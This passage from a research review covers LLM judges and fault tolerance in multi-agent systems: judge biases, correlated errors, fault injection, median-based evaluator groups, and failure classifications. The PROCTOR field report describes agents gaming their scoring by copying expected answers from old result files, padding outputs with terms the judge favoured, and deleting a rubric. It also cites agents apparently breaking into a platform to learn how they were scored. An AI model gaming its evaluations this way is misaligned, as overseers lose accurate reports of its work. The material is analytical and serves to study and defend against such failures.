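Circularity may not explain all of the shrinkage, because ties also pull a win rate towards 0.5. Gemini Flash called 76.7% of its comparisons ties, and GLM-5 called 50.3%. If a judge called half of all comparisons ties and preferred the team's answer in the rest, the team's win rate would be only 0.75. Gemini Flash was also not an entirely independent grader, because it belongs to the same model family as one of the agents in both mixed teams.

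Only voting and the uniform team swapped places in the ranking of the five conditions. The advantage of the team with Haiku over the stronger mixed team fell only from 0.119 to 0.115, which makes that unplanned result more interesting than it first appears. Choosing still beat voting and merging, but its lead of 0.105 over voting is modest given that the panel made the system about a third more expensive.

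The benefit of mixing models is less certain because it depended on which model was grading. In the original panel, Sonnet gave the stronger mixed team a win rate of 0.958 and GPT-5 mini gave it 0.756, both well above their figures for the uniform team. DeepSeek gave the mixed team 0.595 and the uniform team 0.619. The researchers cite DeepSeek, which shares no lineage with any of the agents, as confirming the general pattern. Its grades did favor choosing over voting and merging, but they showed no benefit from mixing models.

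The independent judges, including GPT-4o mini, called all 756 of their comparisons in the uniform-team condition ties. Maryanskyy and colleagues conclude that Opus gives functionally identical answers each time. That is hard to believe of stories and poems, which were part of the test, and GLM-5 expressed a preference in more than half of its comparisons elsewhere. The answers may have been more alike than they would be in normal use, so the result is weak evidence against asking one model several times and picking the best attempt.

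No humans rated any of the answers. If all the judges overvalue the same thing, replacing some with others would not reveal it.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A coordinator that assigns research to agents would constantly face such choices, and often nobody can check them until the work is finished, if at all.

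Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

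The estimate of human accuracy compares the preferred proposal in each pair with scores from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. These researchers agreed with the label 77% of the time. A stricter method, which used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of pairs. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, and the lowest scored about 41%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents at the time. Being good at carrying out work evidently does not ensure that a model can judge plans for it well.

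The test has only 92 pairs, so a model that guesses has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score close to 60%. Some results suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69%.

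In the selection formula, a judge that picks the better of two answers with probability *a*, however far apart they are in quality, has a selector quality of *s = 2a − 1*. An accuracy of 60% gives *s* = 0.20, and 77% gives *s* = 0.54. In the earlier example, where the threshold was 0.5, the mixed team would be barely worth using with the human experts as judges. With Fable 5 as the judge, it would be better to take the uniform team's answer. These estimates treat the experts' preferences as the truth, which is generous.

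The researchers often disagreed with each other. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for preferences they held with strong confidence after a discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. The 77% figure therefore describes human accuracy on unusually clear cases. For a typical pair of proposals, a human judge might be little more useful than a model, though the models still did badly on the clear cases.

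A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the humans had been able to discuss their judgments and the models had not. One author agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other, but argued that a good reasoning model should gain more from extra thinking time than from a staged debate with itself. Another reader calculated that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Both the humans and the models might do better with more time and a chance to look things up.

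Another way to test a judge is to compare its choices with later outcomes instead of opinions. *TastyBench*, an early research update, asked models to predict from summaries which papers would gain citations faster. The models did poorly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of a good project.

### What sways a judge

The bias measured most clearly in these experiments is position bias. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability a model gave that one was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. A coordinator that always lists agent A's message first could therefore be biased for or against A in every close decision. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and average the results. This removes the advantage but doubles the number of model calls, and it doesn't make an unreliable judge reliable. Models that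 were more sensitive to order were less accurate even after averaging.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were given the same rubric as the humans, which included an instruction not to focus on this. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question drove their choice in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

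This bias matters for a coordinator despite the small number of pairs, because a coordinator normally compares answers to the same question. Fable 5's 69% on different-question pairs would overstate its accuracy at that job. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs.

GPT-5.6 Sol improved when Baig and colleagues showed it some of the researchers' past preferences, but Opus 5 did not. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like. A coordinator that learns from a record of its owner's choices could come to rely on the same shortcuts.

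*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists two further biases of single judges: they prefer long answers and text that resembles their own. It is harder to establish how much either bias harms a coordinator's choices, since a long answer may also be better. An experimenter can isolate the effect of length by padding an answer without adding information and checking whether its score rises.

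Sonnet's win rate of 0.958 for the mixed team more likely reflects its own part in choosing the team's answers than a preference for Claude models. The team included Opus, another Claude model, but the baseline answers were also by Opus. If Sonnet simply preferred Claude's style, it would have marked the team down whenever the panel chose an answer by GPT-5.4 or Gemini. A proper test of family preference would have judges from several model families grade the same answers, and check whether each rates its own family's answers higher than the other judges do.

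The harm from leniency, a tendency to score everything too high, depends on how the coordinator uses the scores. If it ranks answers, adding two points to all of them changes nothing. If it accepts every answer that scores at least 7 out of 10, the extra two points let in answers that deserve a 5. Comparing answers in pairs avoids this problem, but a judge may decline to choose. GPT-4o mini called nearly every comparison a tie, which would leave a coordinator choosing at random.

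### One judge or several

In a group of peers, each agent weighs the others' messages separately, so one agent's bias toward long reports affects only its own decisions. A central judge applies the same bias to every agent's message. In the database task, if the coordinator overrates long reports, the agent that writes the longest one has an advantage in every incident, and running more incidents doesn't average out the error. Agents that revise their work against the same judge over many rounds can also learn what the judge overrates.

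Several judges can partly correct one another if their errors differ. Suppose the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ* and are typically of the same size. Averaging the scores of *k* judges reduces the typical error to

*√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)*

times that of one judge. Three judges with unrelated errors have 58% of a single judge's error. If *ρ* is 0.6, three judges still have 86%, and no number of judges gets below 77%, because averaging leaves the shared part untouched. This is separate from the question of how a group of evaluators copes when one of them breaks down or lies.

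The panel in Maryanskyy and colleagues' experiment disagreed a great deal. When its members graded the stronger mixed team, their agreement averaged 0.095 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That measure tends to be low when one judge gives nearly the same verdict every time, as Sonnet did, so it exaggerates the disagreement. Even so, Sonnet's 0.958 and DeepSeek's 0.595 are far enough apart that a developer using only one of them would have reached a very different view of the mixed team depending on which they used.

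Averaging depends on this kind of disagreement, but disagreement doesn't rule out shared errors. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers train many of them to follow instructions closely. The undue attention to the question in *TASTE* appeared across models, so it looks like a shared error that a panel of such models would probably repeat.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models from the same company resemble each other more than models from different companies do. Maryanskyy and colleagues analyzed 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. People declared a tie in 34.9% of cases when both models came from the same family and 28.8% when they did not. The difference is small, and it concerns how good the answers were, not how the models would judge. It supports choosing judges from different families but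 gives no reason to expect their errors to be unrelated.

### Letting the judge check

Judges may do better if they can test an answer instead of only reading it. A survey of judges by You and colleagues describes systems that run code, query a database or use a theorem prover before giving a verdict, and so rely less on how plausible an answer sounds. These judges are slower and more expensive, and they work only where a test exists.

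Models can make very good research decisions when they get measurable results back. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. Sherburn measured how much computation a model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert on each task, with 24 experts taking part. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

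Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the *TASTE* experiment, and designing experiments is a different task from ranking proposals, so the two results are not directly comparable. But feedback plausibly explains much of the difference. A model in *TasteVal* could be wrong about an experiment, see the result and try something else, whereas a model in *TASTE* had to choose without learning anything more. In the database task, a coordinator could get feedback by creating the missing index on a copy of the database and timing the query before deciding whether agent A was right.

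## Tests with faulty agents and with several evaluators

A judge may choose well in normal conditions and still fail when an agent breaks down or a message goes missing. To study such cases, researchers use fault injection, a method that engineers first applied to computer hardware. They run the same task with and without a deliberate fault in one component and record how far its effects spread.

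In the database task, a faulty peer agent might report a cause that it never investigated. A faulty channel might deliver only half of agent B's message. A faulty coordinator might receive three sound messages and pass on the wrong two. The coordinator can compare a bad message from a peer or channel with the others, but nothing checks the coordinator's own output before the repair step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents generally can't see the whole task, so they would also struggle to notice the coordinator's error.

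Most experiments test faulty peers and channels. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) introduces a tool that can disturb agents' messages, model calls and tool calls, but leaves coordination faults to future work. Records of failed runs suggest that coordinators deserve more attention. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,702 runs in which coordination caused or worsened a failure. In 1,379 of them (81%), a moderator, supervisor or aggregation step chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or amplified an error. Because these counts cover only runs in which coordination went wrong, they cannot show whether teams would do better without a moderator.

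### Faulty peers

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. In others they inserted errors into a fifth of the lines in its messages. The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic questions, translation and comparing two answers.

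With faulty agents, performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. This is evidence that a working coordinator limits the damage from a faulty peer. The effect of a faulty coordinator was not tested, because the judge or critic that gave the final answer worked properly in every hierarchical run.

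Two things also weaken the evidence for the ranking. Injected errors sometimes improved the results, especially in a hierarchical system where two agents debate before a judge, because an obvious mistake can make agents recheck their work. Both hierarchical systems were also tested on all four tasks, but each of the other structures included one system tested only on programming, the task that faults harmed most.

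In a side test, Huang and colleagues moved the fault to agents that give instructions. In Camel, a system with two agents, the programming score was 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. These results suggest that faults do more harm in agents that give instructions than in agents that follow them. They are only indirect evidence about coordinators, because neither the instructor nor the product manager chooses among competing answers.

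The researchers also tested two repairs on a chain of three programming agents. Rewritten instructions had lowered the chain's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and altered messages had lowered it to 40.9. Telling every agent to challenge what it received recovered 83% of the first loss and 88% of the second. Adding an inspector that read and corrected every message recovered 95% and 76%, respectively. Peer checking therefore worked about as well as a central reviewer and didn't require an extra agent.

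### Lost and incomplete messages

A later experiment with faulty channels ranked the structures very differently. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Jinhao Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 tasks, from online shopping to software repair, more than 29,000 times in total. When messages were faulty, the flat structure completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for a chain and 3.2% for a hierarchy.

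The reason is how they connected the agents. Their chain ran from a planner to a worker, a verifier and a decision agent. Their hierarchy had one supervisor and one worker. Their flat structure added a second link to the chain, which carried the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent. Five of the six faults in the main test affected the handoff of evidence, and the second link carried a copy from before the fault. When the handoff message never arrived, the flat structure succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others. When the fault occurred before the evidence was sent along the two links, the difference was less than one point.

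The two rankings are therefore compatible. The judge in the earlier hierarchical systems saw work from several agents, while this supervisor depended on one message from one worker. In both experiments, a second source of the same information protected the team. A coordinator with three independent reports can carry on after losing one of them.

Incomplete messages are harder to notice than missing ones. Of 8,335 failures with full records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing, and zero when the evidence never arrived. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was still right, but the run counted as a failure because the task required the evidence too. Because this standard is strict, the failure rates may be higher than a user would judge them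 to be.

A coordinator can catch some of these faults by checking each message for the required content and requesting it again if anything is missing. In a test with 18 runs per condition, such checks combined with automatic resending raised the chain's successes from 0 to 18 when only the first delivery was faulty. When the repeat deliveries were also faulty, the chain failed every run. The flat structure withstood this repeated fault but failed all 18 runs when the fault affected both links.

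### Corrupted messages with no coordinator

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested groups in which nobody filters the messages. Their main results come from five copies of one model playing a stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses stag or hare. Players who choose stag earn 4 each if at least three players choose it, and nothing otherwise. A player who chooses hare always earns 2. The players announce their choices in turn and can read all earlier announcements.

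The researchers secretly reversed some players' choices and had the model write a matching justification. With one player reversed, the hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds, averaged over seven models. With four reversed, it succeeded in 12%. The players' original choices would have led to success in 78%.

Most of the collapse follows directly from the reversal, which changed the action that counted as well as the announcement. If all five players choose stag and the software reverses three of those choices, only two choices for stag remain and the hunt fails, however well the players reason.

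The false announcements probably did some harm of their own. Players were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when every earlier announcement was stag than when none was. This is only a correlation, and the five-player game had no condition without reversals. Liu and colleagues did not test a coordinator, and one that only detected false announcements could not have undone the reversed actions.

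### Faults in routing and delegation

*OrchestraBench* (Yidian Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a coordinator's own decisions. The benchmark is meant for comparing frameworks such as AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI, but the published results don't compare any of them. In the main tests, a single Claude model works through a chain of stages while the prompts simulate faults, so the results show how a model handles those faults. By contrast, *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into existing systems, including MetaGPT and Camel.

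In each of the routing test's 26 tasks, a router must decide whether to call a tool, run code, split the task up or reason directly. A router that applied simple rules to the task labels was right in all 16 cases where the labels fitted and wrong in all ten where they were missing or misleading. Claude read the task descriptions and got all 26 right. A simple word-matching program that read the descriptions also got all ten difficult cases right, so in this small test, what the router read mattered more than how capable it was.

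The next test injected five types of fault into a chain of calculations and then into the same calculations presented as a loan application. The table shows how often the final result was right.

| Fault | Plain arithmetic | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains wrong information | 0% | 0% |
| Agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
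| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

*OrchestraBench* measures how far a fault spreads by its cascade radius, the number of later stages it corrupts. In plain arithmetic, the last three faults corrupted every later stage, or one stage in a three-stage chain and five in a seven-stage chain. Much of this follows from the design, since each stage calculates with the previous result.

Retrying did not help with these three faults, because the model received the same bad input again. But in *LabourCrew* (2026), a system that answers questions about labour law, retries did reduce failures. A supervisor that kept one agent's failure from stopping the others prevented most failed runs, and retries prevented more, probably because many of the faults were temporary, such as timeouts. A coordinator therefore needs to check whether a message is late or wrong before it retries.

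Claude rarely detected wrong content by itself. It recovered from 67% of faults other than tool failures when it was given the correct value from the previous stage and allowed to make corrections, compared with 8% without that value.

*OrchestraBench* also compares ways of splitting up a calculation such as *(a + b) · (c + d)*. A planner produced all three intermediate results, while a model that answered in one step showed only 37% of them. Both always reached the right answer, so the test does not show that poor decomposition causes failures. The difference still matters in practice because a coordinator can only check intermediate results that an agent has written down.

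### Replacing one evaluator with a group

Using several evaluators is one way to protect a team from a faulty one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system called DecentLLMs that does this. In computer science, a "Byzantine" component is one that may behave in any way, whether it is broken or dishonest.

DecentLLMs has separate groups of workers and evaluators, and no single agent leads the process. The workers answer a question in parallel without seeing one another's answers. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency and agreement with known facts, and sends its scores to the other evaluators. The evaluators all apply the same formula to the full set of scores, and the answer with the highest combined score wins.

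The formula matters because an average is easy to distort. Suppose five evaluators, two of them faulty, score two findings in the database task from 0 to 100.

| Finding | Three sound scores | Two false scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well supported | 76, 80, 84 | 0, 0 | 48 | 76 |
| C, weak | 30, 35, 40 | 100, 100 | 61 | 40 |

C has the higher mean score, but A has the higher median. As long as fewer than half the scores are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest sound scores. If three evaluators were faulty instead of two, A's median would drop to 0 and C's would rise to 100.

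A minority of faulty evaluators can still decide the outcome if the sound evaluators disagree enough. Suppose the three sound evaluators scored A at 50, 80 and 90, and C at 40, 60 and 70. Their median scores would favour A by 80 to 60. Adding the same two faulty evaluators would change the medians to 50 for A and 70 for C, so C would win.

DecentLLMs gives each answer five scores per evaluator, so it uses a geometric median, the point *z* that minimises

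*Σ ‖z − A_k‖*

where *A_k* is evaluator *k*'s list of five scores and the bars denote distance. With only one criterion, this is the ordinary median.

Jo and Park tested the limit with eight sound evaluators and a growing number of faulty ones, which gave full marks to one bad answer and zero to the rest. A correct answer won against up to six faulty evaluators. With seven, the bad answer won, although the sound evaluators still outnumbered the faulty ones eight to seven. The geometric median guarantees that a minority cannot move it arbitrarily far, but this does not ensure the right ranking on a scale that ends at 100. The seven faulty evaluators also agreed exactly, while the sound ones disagreed, and a geometric median can fall on a tight cluster that makes up slightly less than half of the scores. On Jo and Park's published scores, a plain median of each answer's total would still have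 picked a correct answer.

The sound evaluators were not very reliable either. Their totals for one wrong answer ranged from 17 to 94, and another wrong answer ranked above two correct ones.

On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with designs in which a leader proposes its own answer and the other agents vote on it. They give these designs scores of 64 with a two-thirds vote and 50 with a simple majority. They did not run the designs on the questions, but assumed that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still win the vote, which is close to the worst case. They also did not test a single evaluator choosing among all the answers, as the coordinator does in the database task, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from having several evaluators.

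DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach agreement regardless of how many agents were faulty. In the leader designs, the delay grew almost in proportion to that number, but only because Jo and Park assumed that faulty leaders would take turns one after another. DecentLLMs also relies on a known limit to how long messages can take. Some such assumption is necessary because no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant might crash, a classical result cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

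### Rewards on a blockchain

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, propose giving much of a coordinator's work to smart contracts. These are programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no participant can secretly alter. The contracts register agents, assign tasks and update reputations. They rank an agent for a task by

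*λ₁ · skill match + λ₂ · reputation − λ₃ · workload*

where the *λ*s are weights. After each task, an agent's new reputation is a weighted average of its old one and its latest score. If the old reputation has a weight of 0.9, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 that scores 0.9 moves up to 0.54.

In a simulation with 20 agents, the success rate rose from 80% to 94% over 50 rounds. But a formula based on skill match and workload determined whether each task succeeded, so the rise does not show that language models did better work. The agents' reputations also stayed close together, all starting at 0.5 and finishing between 0.43 and 0.56.

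The system needed about 67 blockchain transactions per round of five tasks, or about 13 per task. Each transaction took 2.2 seconds to confirm and used about 148,000 units of gas, the measure the Ethereum blockchain uses to charge for computation. Each task therefore used roughly 2 million units. The tests ran on a private test network, so there were no fees and no competing traffic.

Qi and colleagues argue that agents have no reason to overstate their skills, because the payoff formula penalises missing skills. But agents declare their own skills at the start, so an agent that overstates them reduces its penalty and is more likely to get work, at least until poor results lower its ratings. The paper has no proof of honest reporting like the one for APSM. The quality scores also still come from automated measures or from whoever issued the task. A blockchain cannot make those scores accurate,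 though it can preserve them and show how they affected an agent's reputation.

### Errors that evaluators share

A median protects a group from a few evaluators that differ from the rest, but like an average, it does not remove an error that all the evaluators share. If all five evaluators overrate agent C's finding, the finding's median score will be too high even though no evaluator has malfunctioned.

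Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this happens. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth as

*k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)*

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18.

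All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, so a coordinator that treats a unanimous answer as almost certainly correct would be overconfident. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed on, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the judges' tendency to be wrong together.

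The panel was right on 72.0% of these items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli identified the best member from the same answers used in these comparisons, but a developer would have to know in advance which judge was best. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one made up of independent judges.

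Panels can be worthwhile even when their judges make similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online products. These 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a different family helps more than giving the same model another prompt. An evaluator that can test a finding would probably help even more, because its errors would have a different source from those of judges that only read the report.

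## Field reports from running systems

Agents in a running system may revise their work dozens of times against the same judge, which gives them many more chances to find its weaknesses than a one-off test would. PROCTOR, one such system, rewrites the prompts of other agents and keeps changes that do not lower their scores. Most of these agents review legal and commercial documents. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes what went wrong over several months of running such loops.

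### How PROCTOR works

PROCTOR has four agents. The Orchestrator coordinates the others, runs the tests, and is the only agent that can read files or change anything. It sends failed cases to the Critic, which diagnoses the cause but may not suggest new wording. The Optimizer uses the diagnosis to draft a small change to the prompt, and the Teacher grades the draft against a written rubric. If the Teacher approves, the Orchestrator applies the change and runs the tests again. In many of the tests, another language model judges the answers.

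Wahi used ten evaluation suites, each a fixed set of cases with reference answers. Two covered open-ended contract work, with 100 and 47 cases. Seven covered specific contract policies and had fewer than 20 cases each. In the tenth, a model rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5 for qualities such as robustness. A simpler loop rewrote that model's prompt to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores.

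Wahi sorts the failures into four classes according to where the score went wrong. (The paper counts eleven failures, but its list has twelve.)

- **Judge bias.** A judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. It praised the error handling as defensive.
- **Faults in the test program or the metric.** An agent gave correct answers as a list, but the scoring program expected another format and crashed.
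- **Wrong reference answers.** A bug labelled some unlawful or defective clauses as acceptable. When an agent rightly reported that tax clauses were missing, the judge marked it wrong, and the optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.
- **Reward hacking.** Agents raised their scores without doing the task better. Some found old result files that contained the expected answers and copied them. They scored 100% on the 47-case suite, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files.

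The copying was discovered by accident, because one reference answer in that suite wrongly required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation. No honest agent would pass that case, so a perfect score meant that something was wrong. PROCTOR now deliberately includes impossible cases.

Agents can also go outside their own test to find out how they are scored. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents seemed to have broken into another company's platform mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

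### How a deleted rubric won

The clearest failure happened in an early prototype of the loop for rating code:

1. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with placeholder text.
2. The judge, which no longer had any standards to apply, wrote prose that contained none of the required ratings.
3. The test program could not read these replies, so it recorded a default score of 3 for every quality, without reporting a problem.
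4. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because those scores tended to lie closer to 3 than the judge's original ratings did.
5. The selection step kept the version with the lower error, which was the broken one.

A constant score can have a lower average error than real judgment. Suppose experts give four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge puts the directories in the right order but has an average error of 1. A program that always answers 3 has an average error of 0.5, although it can't tell the directories apart. Checking whether the judge ranked the directories correctly would have exposed the broken version.

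The wrong number mattered because the system used it in a loop to decide which prompt to keep and build on. It would have done little harm if a developer had run the test once and read the replies. Running more tests does not solve the problem if each one is another chance for the system to select a bad prompt.

Suppose all candidate prompts are equally good, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1 point. Averaging 100 scores reduces the typical error to 0.1. But an optimizer keeps the candidate with the highest score, which is about 1.5 points too high on average with 10 candidates and about 2.5 with 100. As the search gets longer, more of the winner's score comes from the judge's mistakes. Real differences in quality weaken this effect but do not remove it.

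A judge's consistent mistakes are worse than random ones because an optimizer can exploit them further with each new draft. One judge in Wahi's system favoured explanations that contained certain standard terms. The optimizer instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a block of those terms, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects.

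### Taking the final decision away from the judge

Wahi's remedy is to prevent any component from both proposing and applying a change, and to let simple programs overrule the judge. Before the Teacher sees a draft, a program checks that it adds no more than one example, normally makes no more than two edits, and keeps the prompt's output format the same. The program also rejects any text that tells the agent to open files or run commands. The Teacher cannot reverse a rejection.

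A change *p* to a prompt *S* survives only if

*M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S + p) ≥ R(S)*

where *M* is 1 if the change passes the mechanical checks, *T* is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and *R* is the share of test cases that the agent passes. The last condition alone would not have stopped the deleted rubric, because the measured result had improved. The check on the output format is better suited to that kind of failure.

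Over about fifty rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals by these safeguards. In six cases, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, and only rerunning the tests revealed the damage. Three more were changes that told an agent to read files or run commands, and one was a run that passed an impossible case. The other three make the mechanical checks look more useful than they were. Two were rejections for too many examples, but the Optimizer's instructions allowed three while the program allowed one. The third was the deleted rubric, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human caught.

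Wahi also tried to improve the judge by rewriting its rubric. At first, the judge's ratings exactly matched the reference scores for 25 of the 54 code directories. Over four rounds of tighter definitions, score limits and extra checking steps, the number of matches stayed between 23 and 25. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged but required the judge to give its reasons before its score, and matches rose to 28.

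This is fair evidence that rewriting had stopped helping. The evidence that the new order helped is weak, because the new order gained only three directories over the starting point. Another model, tuned to imitate human reviewers, had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so for most directories the test measured agreement between two models.

Several problems remain. The Teacher is a language model, and the Optimizer can revise a rejected draft up to three times while remembering the Teacher's objections. A draft that passes on the third attempt may have improved, or it may only suit the Teacher better. The scan for forbidden instructions catches only phrasings listed in advance. No mechanical rule can detect whether the judge has mistaken a trivial defect for a serious one.

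PROCTOR also sets some cases aside to test whether improvements carry over to cases the Optimizer has not seen. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on the 19 set aside. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and repeating an unchanged test typically moved a result by up to one case.

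The account has a single author, and every agent used models from one company's family. Wahi could not release the system, so nobody else can repeat the tests. The reported rates may not apply elsewhere, but a documented failure still proves that the failure can happen. The token counts also help explain why faulty measurement matters so much. In one recorded run, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

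### Where recorded runs go wrong

PROCTOR's failures come from one developer's systems. Researchers have looked for broader patterns in execution traces, the records of what each agent wrote and did during a run. The best-known classification, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived it by having experts read traces from several popular multi-agent frameworks.

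| Group | Examples | Share of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task's instructions | 44.2% |
| Coordination | An agent ignores another's input or doesn't ask about an ambiguity | 32.3% |
| Checking | The team stops too early or accepts a wrong result | 23.5% |

Problems with coordination and checking account for 55.8% of the failures found in 1,642 traces. One run can contain several failures, and some of them may not affect the result, so this figure doesn't show how many failed runs a better coordinator would rescue. The data also come from older models, such as GPT-4o, in systems whose checking agents often did only superficial checks.

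*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to newer models. A wrong check appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Checking therefore remains a common weakness, but the gap between failed and successful traces comes partly from how wrong checks are recorded. If an agent approves a wrong answer and the run fails, the reader of the trace will record a wrong check. The paper's overall rate for coordination failures, 32.3%, matches MAST's exactly, so it probably repeats the original result and should not count as a second measurement.

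Errors are also common in runs that succeed. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 traces, more than half of them from the MAST collection. A language model searched for local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, and people checked a sample of its labels. The model found at least one such error in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones.

The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in 34.6% of cases. An orchestrator intervened in 9.8%, and a peer agent repaired the error in 1.4%. In 17.6% of cases, the error carried into later work unrepaired. The roughly sevenfold difference between orchestrators and peers supports the case for giving one agent an overview. However, the counts combine nine different set-ups and do not adjust for whether a run had an orchestrator or a peer that could have helped.

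Huang and colleagues then tested whether repairing these errors would change the result. They restored a run to the point just before an error and continued it twice, once with the error left in and once with it corrected. For five of the seven set-ups, the table shows how often runs that had originally failed then succeeded.

| System and task | Error left in | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% |
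| MathChat, general knowledge | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, general assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

Only the first two rows show a clear benefit. In the third, continuing the run again without a correction rescued 42.1% of failures, so a developer who corrected an error and saw the run succeed could easily have credited the correction when the run would have succeeded anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections and was probably stronger than the models in the teams, so part of the gain on knowledge questions may come from a better model having worked on the answer.

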